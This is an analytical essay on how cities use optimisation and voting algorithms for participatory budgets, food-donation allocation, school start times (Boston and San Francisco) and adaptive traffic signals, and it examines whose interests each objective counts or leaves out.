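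The method's results can be hard to explain, as when a southern project with 40 votes wins and a northern one with 60 loses. It can also favour many cheap projects over one expensive project that would do more good. A city can reduce this bias by giving more expensive projects more credit in the calculation. The method also rewards free-riding. A northerner who is confident that a playground will win can leave it off her ballot and save her €333 for something else, but the playground loses if too many of her neighbours do the same.

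Equal shares also treats voters equally whatever their needs. A neighbourhood with no park gets no more per voter than one with three, and people who do not vote get no share. In Aarau, fewer than one resident in ten voted. The city could use surveys to learn more about the others. *Improving City Life via Legitimate and Participatory Policy-making* (Wellings, Majumdar and Fricker, 2023) analyses answers from 1,204 people in Aarau and proposes a measure of legitimacy that separates clear collective preferences from unclear ones, which could help a city decide where to consult further.

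### Models that vote for people

Residents can vote on a budget once a year, but a food charity cannot hold a vote every time a shop offers it bread. Virtual democracy is a proposal for making such frequent decisions. People answer questions about imaginary cases, and software uses their answers to model each person's preferences. It then decides real cases by combining the votes that the models predict.

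In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) tried the idea on dilemmas for driverless cars, though the resulting system was never used in a car. They used about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people had made on the Moral Machine website, roughly 14 per person. Each choice was between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar method to a real service, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. For each donation, somebody has to choose which organisation gets it. A nearby organisation means a shorter trip for the volunteer, but one further away may need the food more.

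The researchers worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Participants helped to choose the factors that should count, including travel time, local poverty and how long an organisation had waited since its last donation. They then compared pairs of imaginary organisations. Suppose a shelter is 10 minutes away and last got food two weeks ago, while a pantry is 16 minutes away and has waited six weeks. If a volunteer picks the pantry, she values four extra weeks of waiting more than six minutes of driving, so a week must be worth more than 1.5 minutes to her. After many such answers, the software might estimate that she scores organisations like this:

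score = 2 × weeks since last donation − minutes of driving

The pantry then scores −4 and the shelter −6, so her model ranks the pantry higher. A model for someone who gives a week only one point would score the shelter −8 and the pantry −10, and so rank the shelter higher.

When a real donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count to recommend recipients, and a member of staff makes the final choice. Participants also decided how much weight each group's models should get. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent.

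Participants generally felt that their models represented them. When the researchers ran the system on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without making volunteers travel further. These results are encouraging, but only a few dozen people took part, and all had some connection with the charity. A city would have to model people who distrust it and disagree much more sharply.

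A model will sometimes mispredict what its owner would choose. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that a Borda count is still likely to put two options in the right order despite random errors, if the true difference between them is large enough. With many voters, mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

Leaving out an important factor can cause mistakes that all point the same way and so do not cancel out. Robertson and colleagues describe a project on choosing student volunteers for conferences. One participant suggested giving priority to students who needed a visa to attend, and pointed out that organisers who had never needed one might not think of this. Asking people which factors to include does not always settle the matter. For nearly every factor in that project and in one about kidney transplants, some participants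 thought it very important and others strongly opposed using it.

Minorities can also lose out even when every model is accurate. Noothigattu and colleagues combined people's models by averaging the weights they gave to each factor. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that when there are two groups and the members of each agree among themselves, the smaller group wins less than its proportional share of disputes under this method. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. A Borda count with one vote per person does not solve this, because with only two options it is the same as majority rule. A city that wanted to balance wins and losses over time would first have to decide which groups to track.

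People's answers can change too. For *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues held ten sessions over two weeks in which they asked people the same questions about who should get a kidney. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Some of these changes may have been second thoughts and others noise, but a model fitted to a single session cannot distinguish between them or account for what the person it models later learns from neighbours. In another experiment that Robertson and colleagues discuss, people who had used an algorithm to divide up tasks wanted to talk and reach their own compromises.

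Consent is also a problem, because someone who agrees to answer questions about hypothetical food donations has not necessarily agreed to every vote a model later casts in her name. The charity's participants at least helped build their models and could judge whether the results represented them. If a city built models from residents' old survey answers or 311 calls, most residents would not know that models were voting for them. A city using this method should ask permission for each type of decision, show residents how their models have voted, and let them correct or withdraw their models.

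## Setting weights and limits for a school timetable

A school bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start at different times. Staggered start times save money, but they mean that some children start very early and others finish late. Early starts are especially hard on teenagers, whose body clocks shift during puberty. Sleep advocates have pressed American school districts for years to start high schools later, and some are now doing so, according to Valley (2026), in *Are schools hitting snooze on an easy academic boost?*

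Boston in 2017 and San Francisco in 2021 used optimisation software to choose start times for all their public schools, and two researchers helped both cities. Boston dropped its timetable 15 days after announcing it, while San Francisco put its own into use.

### Turning Boston's goals into an objective

Boston's start times mostly dated from 1990, when the district put its schools into three groups that were supposed to swap times every five years but never did. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) found that elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Nearly three-quarters of high-school students started before 8:00.

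The district began consulting residents in 2016 and came away with four goals, which it wanted to meet fairly across the city:

- Start more high-school students after 8:00.
- Send fewer elementary pupils home after 4:00.
- Give priority to schools with many special-education pupils.
- Spend the savings on buses in classrooms.

Software needs these goals as numbers. Bertsimas and colleagues gave each goal a cost and a weight, and looked for the timetable with the lowest total:

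total cost = Σ w(g) × [Σ c(g, S, t) + Σ d(g, S, t, S′, t′)]

The outer sum runs over the goals, and w(g) is the weight of goal g. The cost c applies to a single school S that starts at time t, and could be, for example, the number of high-school students who would start before 8:00. The cost d applies to a pair of schools, S and S′, because whether they can share a bus depends on both start times.

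The pair costs are a proxy for the number of buses, since planning full routes for every possible timetable would take far too long. Two bus trips score −1 if one bus can go straight from the first to the second, and the score rises to 0 as the wait between them grows. This proxy alone gave too few schools early or late starts, so the researchers added another pair cost to spread the times out.

### A timetable for three schools

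Suppose a district has one high school and two elementary schools, North and South. Each can start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, and elementary pupils who start at 9:30 leave after 4:00. The district sets these weights:

- 10 points if the high school starts before 8:00
- 4 points for each elementary school that finishes after 4:00
- 6 points for each pair of schools that start together, because they cannot share buses

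There are 27 possible timetables. The table shows the current one and those with the lowest score for each amount of change.

| Timetable | High school | North | South | Points | Total hours moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 14 | 0 |
| Small change | 8:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 10 | 1 |
| Swap | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 4 | 2 |
| Overhaul | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 0 | 4 |

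These four timetables form a trade-off curve, because the district can lower the score only by moving schools further. If change adds no points, the software picks the overhaul, which moves every school. If each hour of change adds 3 points, the overhaul scores 12 and the swap scores 10, so the software picks the swap. Above 5 points an hour, it keeps the current timetable.

The small change does not win at any penalty per hour, although it is on the curve and the district might prefer it. At 5 points an hour, for instance, it scores 15, while the swap and the current timetable both score 14. A weighted sum can miss compromises like this, but the district could find this one by limiting the total change to one hour.

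The form of the penalty matters too. Another timetable, which leaves North unchanged and moves South from 9:30 to 7:30, also scores 0 with four hours of change. Squaring each school's hours before adding them gives 8 for that timetable and 6 for the overhaul, so it favours spreading the disruption across schools.

None of the three weights penalizes a 7:30 start for young children, and both the swap and the overhaul start North at 7:30. If the district forbids elementary starts before 8:00 and puts no weight on change, the best timetable starts the high school at 9:30 and both elementary schools at 8:30. It scores 6, because the elementary schools can no longer share buses. The district can then decide whether a later start for North is worth the extra buses.

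### What Boston's trade-off curve left out

Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for Boston. One curve plotted the number of buses against how well school start times matched a survey in which parents and staff had scored times from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0, and the district gave parents' answers twice the weight of staff's. Each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

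Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but opinions differed widely even within a school. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a Boston Public Schools presentation to the School Committee that governs the district, quotes a parent who suggested taking preferences "largely off the table". The district mostly did so and turned to broader goals.

People who disagree about the best start time can still agree about a bad one. Parents split between 8:00 and 9:30 may nearly all think 7:15 is too early for a five-year-old. The four goals penalised late finishes for young children but not early starts.

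The preference score would also have been hard to trust because schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower survey response rates. The researchers could not tell whether poorer families wanted different times for their younger children.

### The proposed timetable and the revolt

The plan did very well on the district's own measures. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free up to $18 million for classrooms. But it would also have changed the times of 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017), with a median change of an hour.

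The School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, and families learned their schools' times the next day. Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. The Mendell Elementary School's day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. At the committee's next meeting, more than 80 people signed up to complain. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, said she already couldn't afford after-school programmes (WGBH, *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students*, 2017). A petition against the changes gathered about 8,500 signatures, and the district dropped the new times on 22 December. It kept the new bus routes, which had already taken 50 buses off the road.

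Superintendent Tommy Chang had defended the timetable as fairer. Before the plan, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start that early. This closed the gap by giving more children in every group an early start, including Black and Latino children, who were already more likely to have one.

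Figures for all ages together looked much better. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. Under the old timetable, only 39 per cent of white students, the best-placed group, started in that hour. The plan moved so many high schools into this popular hour that it could improve the overall figures while making elementary times worse.

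The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, opposed the plan with two other groups that spoke for families it was meant to help. They supported later start times for high schools, but in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they pointed out that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. They also argued that the same times burden some families more than others, because parents in low-wage jobs are less able to rearrange their shifts or pay for care when school ends at 1:55. In the objective, this would mean a larger penalty for the same start time at a school where more parents have inflexible jobs.

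Even the benefit to teenagers was less clear than the sleep research suggested. Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee* (2018) reports that a youth programme asked roughly three dozen students about the change, and all of them opposed it. Some worked after school or collected younger siblings. The sample is too small to represent the city's students, but it showed a drawback that the four goals left out.

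### Why did Boston's plan fail?

One explanation is that the district put too little weight on stability. Bertsimas and colleagues report exploring the trade-offs of limiting change with the district, so the software could have taken stability into account. The Regulatory Review suggests that rerunning the software with more weight on stability might have won more support, but warns that this would have reduced equity. Keeping every school's old time would have preserved the advantage of richer neighbourhoods.

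The district may not have needed such a large change to meet its health goals. Bertsimas and colleagues found that it could reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost, so some of the disruption may have come from also trying to save money. City Council President Michelle Wu asked the district to publish the options it had considered and what each would cost, which would have helped to show whether it did.

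Another explanation is that the district consulted families about principles without showing them the consequences. It reported engaging about 20,000 people, but roughly half of those were website views. Members of the Boston Education Justice Alliance wrote in the Bay State Banner that officials had asked parents about later start times for high schools but never about earlier ones for elementary schools. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the goals as a standard "agreed upon by the community", but families who agree that teenagers need sleep can still disagree about how many young children should get up at six so that teenagers can sleep later.

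The district had promised exceptions for schools with many pupils who had serious medical needs, and it should have made that promise a constraint on the timetable. The Henderson School taught such children alongside others, but its start still moved from 8:30 to 7:15. One three-year-old there had a feeding tube, and her family needed almost two hours to get ready to leave the house. The district offered families letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but no way to appeal a single school's time and have it recalculated.

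Finally, the people who lost might have objected to any plan. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, by Ito, describes a photograph in which nearly all the protesters were white, although only about 15 per cent of families in the district were. Ito thinks more people would have supported the plan if they had understood its aims. But self-interest among privileged families cannot explain why the NAACP and parents like Rodriguez opposed it.

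The most convincing explanation is that the timetable left out some costs and the district disclosed it late. Publishing a draft would probably have revealed the 7:15 starts and 1:55 finishes while the district could still add limits. An appeal would have helped the Henderson, but it could hardly have dealt with 105 schools at once. Some families would still have protested, though probably fewer.

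### San Francisco's good-enough timetables

San Francisco asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help in December 2020. He and his colleagues used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from Boston's 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand timetables that kept bus costs under control. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints and see the best remaining options, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works.

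This is called interactive optimisation. Officials can look at a timetable, notice what is wrong with it and add a limit, so they don't need to state all their weights at the start. They also don't have to wait for a researcher to run the software. Officials still choose which boxes to tick, so residents have only as much control as officials give them.

The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and aligned the finishing times of many nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together. The researchers put the savings at nearly $5.5 million a year. The district had estimated about $3 million in its announcement (SFUSD, 2021).

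The changes were much smaller than Boston's. Of the 127 schools in the district's breakdown, 48 kept their times and only 15 moved by an hour or more.

In 2022 the district surveyed families and staff. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 people. That figure is probably the number invited, since Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, a student poster on the survey, counts 6,304 responses. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, slightly better than neutral, but it varied greatly with the time people got:

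| Parents whose school got | Average satisfaction (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Their first choice | 4.09 |
| Their second choice | 2.73 |
| Their third choice | 1.84 |

African American respondents averaged 2.98. Response rates ranged from under 10 per cent at some schools to almost 50 per cent at others. Reweighting the replies to match the district's population barely changed the average, but families who did not reply may have felt differently. The survey covered only elementary and K–8 schools (SFUSD (2022)), so it left out the families of most of the teenagers the later starts were meant to help.

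### Was it the method?

In *Later school start times need not blow up transportation budgets*, Delarue presents San Francisco as evidence that optimisation tools help districts start school later. The tools clearly helped with the buses, but it is harder to know how much they helped prevent a revolt, because San Francisco had other advantages.

California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by July 2022. San Francisco's officials therefore had to change many start times even if families objected, and could point to the state when they did. Boston's officials had medical advice but no such deadline.

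The pandemic had also kept San Francisco's schools off their normal timetables for more than a year, so a new start time in August 2021 disrupted families less than it would have in an ordinary year. Many parents were probably glad just to have their children back in school. The old system was also unusually complicated, with 19 different start times, which made a simpler one attractive.

The amount of change is a more likely cause of the difference than the length of notice, since Boston announced its times about nine months before they would take effect, while San Francisco gave families less than three months. The interactive method may deserve some credit for letting officials see the disruption and limit it, but officials could also have added a penalty on change to Boston's slower software. A single success under such favourable conditions is encouraging evidence for the method, but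 a district with no legal deadline and a settled routine should expect more resistance.

### Learning what people want from draft maps

Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer have since applied the interactive approach to San Francisco's plan for school zones. In *Optimization Meets Participation* (2025), they found that people struggled to list their constraints in advance. Some did not realize that a highway or a steep hill mattered until they saw a map that put it between a child and a school.

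The researchers therefore had the software draw maps that met the current constraints, asked participants to review the maps and revise the constraints, and then repeated the process. The resulting maps showed the trade-offs. Maps with six large zones reduced the number of high-poverty schools in simulations. Maps with 18 small zones kept children closer to home but did not reduce segregation compared with the existing system. Participants could then rate the maps, and the district could combine their ratings using a stated rule.

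The school board has since chosen guaranteed local places over zones, even though the maps were good. Residents can spend many hours refining an option that a board later abandons, so a board should say early how firmly it is committed to that option.

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools in North Carolina took weights directly from a survey. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 8,000 responses were used to weight four goals: efficient transport, a mix of richer and poorer pupils, stable routes from one school to the next, and compact boundaries. The weights were adjusted for groups that had responded less often. A survey reaches far more people than a mapping session, but its weights are harder to interpret, because rating transport "twice as important" as social mixing doesn't specify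 how many extra miles a more mixed school is worth.

Language models could make the interactive approach cheaper. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested AI agents that helped users choose start times for ten San Francisco schools. Each school had three possible times, giving 59,049 possible timetables. The agents found the user's best timetable in 65 per cent of full conversations but only 17 per cent of single exchanges, even when the user tried to explain everything at once.

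The users in the experiment were also language models, each with a hidden formula for scoring timetables. These formulas made it possible to check the answers across nearly 3,500 conversations, but real parents may have no fixed formula to discover. The agents served one user at a time, so a district that gave one to every parent would still need a rule for combining the parents' preferences.

### A checklist for setting and publishing weights

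1. **Look for missing costs.** For every goal, ask what the software could do to meet it that residents would hate. A penalty for late finishes needs a matching limit on early starts.
2. **Express weights as exchange rates.** "Moving 100 children by an hour counts as much as $50,000 in bus costs" is a claim that residents can dispute. "Stability: 0.3" is not.
3. **Make promises into constraints.** Publish what each one costs, so that residents can see what it would take to add another.
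4. **Put the current timetable on the curve.** Show the best alternatives at several levels of change, including compromises that no set of weights would select.
5. **Show every school its time before the vote.** Publish at least three complete drafts and leave enough time to revise them.
6. **Report results by age, income and race together.** Give the share of each group with a bad time as well as the gaps between groups.
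7. **Check who is missing from the survey.** Talk to families at schools with low response rates before using the answers to set weights.
8. **Allow appeals with a price attached.** When a school asks for a different time, rerun the software and publish the effect on buses and on other schools.
9. **Keep a dated record.** It should list the goals, weights and constraints, who approved them, and which changes must go back to the elected board.

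## Dividing waiting time between road users in traffic control

Traffic signals divide waiting time between road users every minute or so, because a green light for one road is a red light for another. This is similar to a school district deciding who gets the inconvenient hours, though a district does that only about once a year. Every road user's loss can be measured in seconds, but the city still has to decide whose waiting time to count.

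### How an adaptive signal chooses who goes

Older signals follow a preset plan, sometimes with small adjustments when a sensor detects a car. An adaptive signal keeps recalculating its timings as traffic changes. One of the best-documented examples is Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. As Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, describe it, each junction repeats four steps:

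1. Cameras detect vehicles approaching and leaving.
2. Software predicts arrivals over the next two minutes, using data from neighbouring junctions about the traffic they are about to release.
3. It groups vehicles that are close together and looks for the order of groups that gives the lowest total delay.
4. It sets the lights to match, sends its own forecast to the next junctions, and starts again, as often as once a second.

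Suppose ten cars are about to arrive on the main road while one car waits on a side street. Letting the single car go first might delay each of the ten by 8 seconds, a total of 80. Holding it back might delay it by only 20 seconds, so the software makes it wait. If more groups of cars keep coming, it keeps waiting until the main road's green light reaches the maximum length that the signal's settings allow. For the pilot, the researchers raised that maximum to give the software more flexibility.

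Other systems are designed to shorten queues or reduce the number of stops. A single car never makes a long queue, so a system that measures only queue length can leave it waiting for a very long time. In reinforcement learning, software finds good timings by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and gets a higher score for reducing the quantity its designers chose. The designers must still decide whose delay counts toward the score.

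### What cities have measured

Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend changes to existing signal plans, and city engineers decide whether to apply them. It needs no new equipment at the junction. According to Google (2025), it was running in 18 cities, including at 114 junctions in Boston. Vancouver began a free pilot in July 2026, which will run until the end of 2027 according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

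In Hangzhou, Alibaba's City Brain combines traffic and weather data and adjusts the lights itself, according to Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China*. Shanghai's police use a similar system, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) gives results for one junction. The mapping company Amap started a newer system at nearly 100 Beijing junctions in November 2026. *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026), from 人民網日本語版, the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, reports the system's first figures.

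| System | Reported effect | Where the figures come from | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surtrac, 9 junctions | Travel time down 26%, waiting down 41% | Its developers, Smith and colleagues | People on foot, bicycles and buses, and drivers on quieter routes |
| Green Light | "Potential" for up to 30% fewer stops | Google | Anyone not driving |
| City Brain, 128 junctions | Car speed up 15.3% | Officials and Alibaba, in Kazinform | Anyone outside a car |
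| Amap, about 100 junctions | Time stopped down 19.4% | 人民網日本語版 | Anyone outside a vehicle |
| Shanghai, 1 junction | Vehicle speed up 14.4% | Shanghai Municipal Government | Pedestrians, and drivers on the road that lost green time |

Surtrac's developers measured its effect by driving the 12 busiest routes through the area, in March 2012 under the old signals and in June under the new ones. Eight of the 12 routes improved in each rush hour. The developers left faster service for pedestrians and priority for buses as later improvements.

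The size of such gains depends heavily on how bad the old signals were. Henry Liu developed a similar tool that cut stops by as much as 30 per cent in Birmingham, Michigan. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, he gives that figure little weight because the town had been using fixed timings based on old traffic counts. The same article notes that Google's results come from 70 junctions. Guo and Leong (2025), in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, also found better traffic flow in City Brain's pilot corridors, so the benefit to drivers is probably real. None of these figures measures whether other people ended up worse off.

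### One junction, counted two ways

A simplified junction shows how much depends on the objective. A main road carries 900 vehicles an hour and a side street carries 100. They share a 90-second cycle, so each road's green is the other's red. A vehicle has a red ÷ 90 chance of arriving on red, and then waits half the red on average:

average wait = (red ÷ 90) × (red ÷ 2) = red² ÷ 180

If the side street gets g seconds of green, total vehicle-delay in an hour is:

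900 × g² ÷ 180 + 100 × (90 − g)² ÷ 180

This is smallest when 900 × g = 100 × (90 − g), which gives g = 9. Green time is then proportional to traffic. (The Beijing article illustrates the same rule with a traffic ratio of 8 to 2, which gives green times of 80 and 20 seconds.) Vehicles on the side street wait 36 seconds on average, and those on the main road wait about half a second.

The same calculation can use people instead of vehicles. If each car carries 1.2 people and ten of the side street's vehicles are buses carrying 40 each, the main road has 1,080 people an hour and the side street has 508. Replacing the vehicle counts of 900 and 100 with these numbers gives the side street about 29 seconds of green and cuts its average wait to 21 seconds. Total person-delay falls by about 18 per cent, while total vehicle-delay rises by about 54 per cent.

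An official could correctly call the second plan an 18 per cent improvement or a 54 per cent deterioration. The 54 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because the average main-road driver waits only about 4 seconds longer.

The model assumes that vehicles arrive at a steady rate and that waiting vehicles all leave the instant the light turns green. Real queues take time to clear, and allowing for that would increase the delay caused by red lights on the busy road and so favour that road further. The model also ignores pedestrians, the seconds lost at each change of lights, turning vehicles, neighbouring junctions and the possibility that people change their route.

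### People the sensors miss

Pedestrians usually cross the main road while the side street has a green light. At 1.2 metres a second, someone can walk about 11 metres, or roughly three lanes, in a 9-second green. If 200 people an hour cross there on foot, counting each of them the same as a person in a car would raise the side street's green from 9 seconds to 21, even if the street had no buses.

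In Pittsburgh, pedestrians and cyclists noticed they were waiting longer while cars waited less. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* attributes this to cameras trained on vehicles. "The initial system was very good at moving cars," the city's chief traffic engineer, Nick Ross, told the magazine. A cycling advocate quoted in The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart* thought the main practical effect was to encourage jaywalking.

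The city and the developers responded. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* forecast, from a preliminary analysis of selected junctions, that upgrading all 50 of Pittsburgh's Surtrac junctions would increase walk time by 20 to 70 per cent. Longer walk signals do not necessarily mean shorter waits, however. By 2022 most Pittsburgh signals gave pedestrians a walk phase without a button press, and the city was testing cameras that detect pedestrians (Southwestern Pennsylvania Commission's *SPC Traffic Ops and Safety Meeting* (2022)).

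A traffic signal records only the first press of a pedestrian button, so it can't distinguish one person waiting from a crowd of thirty. Levinson (2026), in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, estimated the number of pedestrians from the timing of those first presses. In general, the sooner somebody presses the button, the busier the crossing probably is. For one day in 2018, this method gave about 332,000 crossings at 174 Sydney junctions. The average wait was 39.8 seconds assuming everybody waits for the walk signal, or 29.8 seconds allowing for people who cross early.

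Vehicles at Sydney's junctions waited 10.4 seconds on average, as Levinson (2026), in *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, reports. He then calculated what would happen at 95 junctions if signals aimed to serve the first pedestrian within 30 seconds. Pedestrians would save 440 hours, but vehicles would lose 886. At 1.2 people per vehicle, the change is worthwhile only if a minute of waiting on foot counts more than 2.42 times as much as a minute in a car:

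886 × 1.2 ÷ 440 = 2.42

Weighting pedestrian and vehicle time equally would therefore not justify the change at all 95 junctions taken together. A city could reasonably give pedestrian time more weight, since pedestrians already wait longer, but it should say so openly. The obvious places to start are the 29 junctions where pedestrians and vehicles both saved time.

### Side streets and short cuts

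Drivers on minor roads can lose out too. A longer east–west green and a shorter north–south green raised the average speed at the Shanghai junction. An average can improve while everyone on the smaller road waits longer, so a city should publish results for each approach to a junction.

A side street can also have the opposite problem, too much traffic. Macfarlane argues in *Your Navigation App Is Making Traffic Unmanageable* that navigation apps typically minimise each driver's own travel time, regardless of whether a residential street can absorb the traffic. A councilman in Brookhaven, Georgia, told the NZ Herald that some residential streets had gained 45,000 cars a day. He said the apps had not created this traffic but had shown drivers routes that only locals used to know.

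It is hard to prove how much of the extra traffic the apps cause. Waze told the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) that it had seen no data showing unusually heavy use of any one residential street. Los Angeles's transport department, which receives data from Waze, could not attribute the extra traffic to any one cause, according to WGBH's *The road less traveled* (2016).

An adaptive signal could make the problem worse. If 100 of the main road's 900 vehicles in the example divert to the side street, the rule that minimises vehicle delay raises the side street's green from 9 seconds to 18. The average wait there falls from 36 seconds to 29, which makes the short cut faster. The app could detect this and recommend the route to more drivers, creating a feedback loop in which each system's decisions shape the data the other uses.

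Residents have tried to keep drivers off their streets by reporting fake accidents on Waze, but cities have better tools. Waze refused to remove three roads in Los Altos Hills, California, from its map until the city put up signs banning through traffic (Brasuell, 2017, *Cities Seeking New Weapons in the Battle Against Waze-Induced Traffic*). Speed bumps and one-way streets work without the company's cooperation. They can push traffic on to the next street, though, so residents there should also have a say.

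### Maximum waits, person weights and bus priority

The table applies three remedies to the example junction. The delays are totals for one hour.

| Rule | Side street's green | Average wait, side street | Average wait, main road | Vehicle-delay | Person-delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least vehicle-delay | 9 s | 36 s | 0.5 s | 68 min | 317 min |
| No red longer than 60 s | 30 s | 20 s | 5.0 s | 108 min | 259 min |
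| Least person-delay | 29 s | 21 s | 4.6 s | 104 min | 259 min |
| Long green only when a bus is coming | 55 s in 10 cycles, 8 s in 30 | 27 s | 4.5 s | 113 min | 179 min |

A maximum wait is a constraint, so it protects someone on the side street however busy the main road becomes. It also protects a pedestrian the sensors have missed, if the walk signal comes on automatically. Its weakness is that it applies even when no one is waiting. Without the buses, the 60-second limit would increase total person-delay by 60 per cent.

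In January 2018 Sydney cut the longest signal cycle in its city centre from 110 seconds to 90. According to *Green Lights More Often*, by the campaign group Better Streets, official documents that the group obtained through an information request show that pedestrian waits fell by up to 40 per cent on some streets. But traffic loses a few seconds at every change of lights, and shorter cycles mean more changes.

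Weighting by people works well only if the city knows how many people each vehicle carries. Treating every bus as full would give an empty bus the priority of 33 cars. Weighting by people also does little for a cyclist riding alone, who counts for less than the average car.

Bus priority produces the lowest person-delay in the example, 43 per cent below the first rule, because the side street gets a long green only in the ten cycles when a bus is coming. This assumes that the signal has data on each bus at the start of the cycle. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reports that Pittsburgh planned nearly 150 more adaptive junctions, partly to reduce bus idling. Software can make similar allowances for other road users, such as holding a green for two more seconds when a cyclist is approaching. In Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves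 traffic for all road users* (2018), Karen Lightman of Carnegie Mellon says that policymakers have to choose among these priorities.

### Paying with patience

None of these rules takes account of how urgent a journey is, or of who had to wait yesterday. "Karma" mechanisms are meant to do both. Each driver has an account of credits that nobody can buy or sell. Drivers bid credits for priority, the highest bidder goes first, and the system shares out the credits spent. Someone who yields today therefore has more credits to bid on another day.

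*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives an example in which two drivers bid credits to go first. Blue is in a hurry and bids 6, while Orange, who has 9 credits, bids 3. Blue goes first and gives up 6 credits, which the system divides equally between them, so Orange's balance rises to 12.

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) shows that a karma scheme can be both efficient and fair over time if drivers are alike and think ahead. If drivers paid with money instead of karma, the rich could buy their way through every junction. *CARMA* (2022) proposes a related scheme for rush-hour roads that treats people on different incomes more equally than tolls do, but acknowledges that it is hard to implement and less intuitive for commuters.

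Bidding credits for priority at junctions suits automated cars better than today's streets. A driver who wins a bid may still be stuck behind one who lost, and pedestrians would need accounts too. People who are always in a hurry, such as a parent with two jobs, would run out of credits. Some food banks already bid for donations in a similar system, but they make a few considered bids a day, whereas a driver might pass twenty junctions in a morning.

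### Fairness in simulated and real traffic

Researchers have also tried to build fairness into the signals themselves. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) adapted SCOOT and SCATS, two older adaptive systems that run signals in hundreds of cities. One change shortens a road's green when vehicles on the other roads have built up a lot of waiting time. The other can switch the lights early for a vehicle that has just missed a green. They simulated both, along with a queue-based method called Max-Pressure, on five junctions in Esslingen, Germany.

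| Controller | Average delay | Longest delay | Median delay, main road | Median delay, side roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed timings | 325 s | 2,677 s | 318 s | 338 s |
| Max-Pressure | 145 s | 1,247 s | 133 s | 164 s |
| Standard SCOOT/SCATS | 127 s | 878 s | 115 s | 138 s |
| With waiting time counted | 114 s | 852 s | 98 s | 129 s |
| With early switching | 129 s | 808 s | 115 s | 140 s |

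Counting waiting time reduced both the average and the longest delay, so pursuing fairness did not reduce efficiency in this case. But the median driver on the main road saved 17 seconds and the median driver on a side road only 9, which widened the gap between them. A separate breakdown by Riehl and colleagues shows the gap in average delay narrowing from 6 seconds to 2, but it also shows drivers from both kinds of road waiting longer than before, which is hard to reconcile with a lower overall average. The simulation is therefore decent evidence that counting waiting time shortens delays, but weak evidence that it makes delays fairer between roads.

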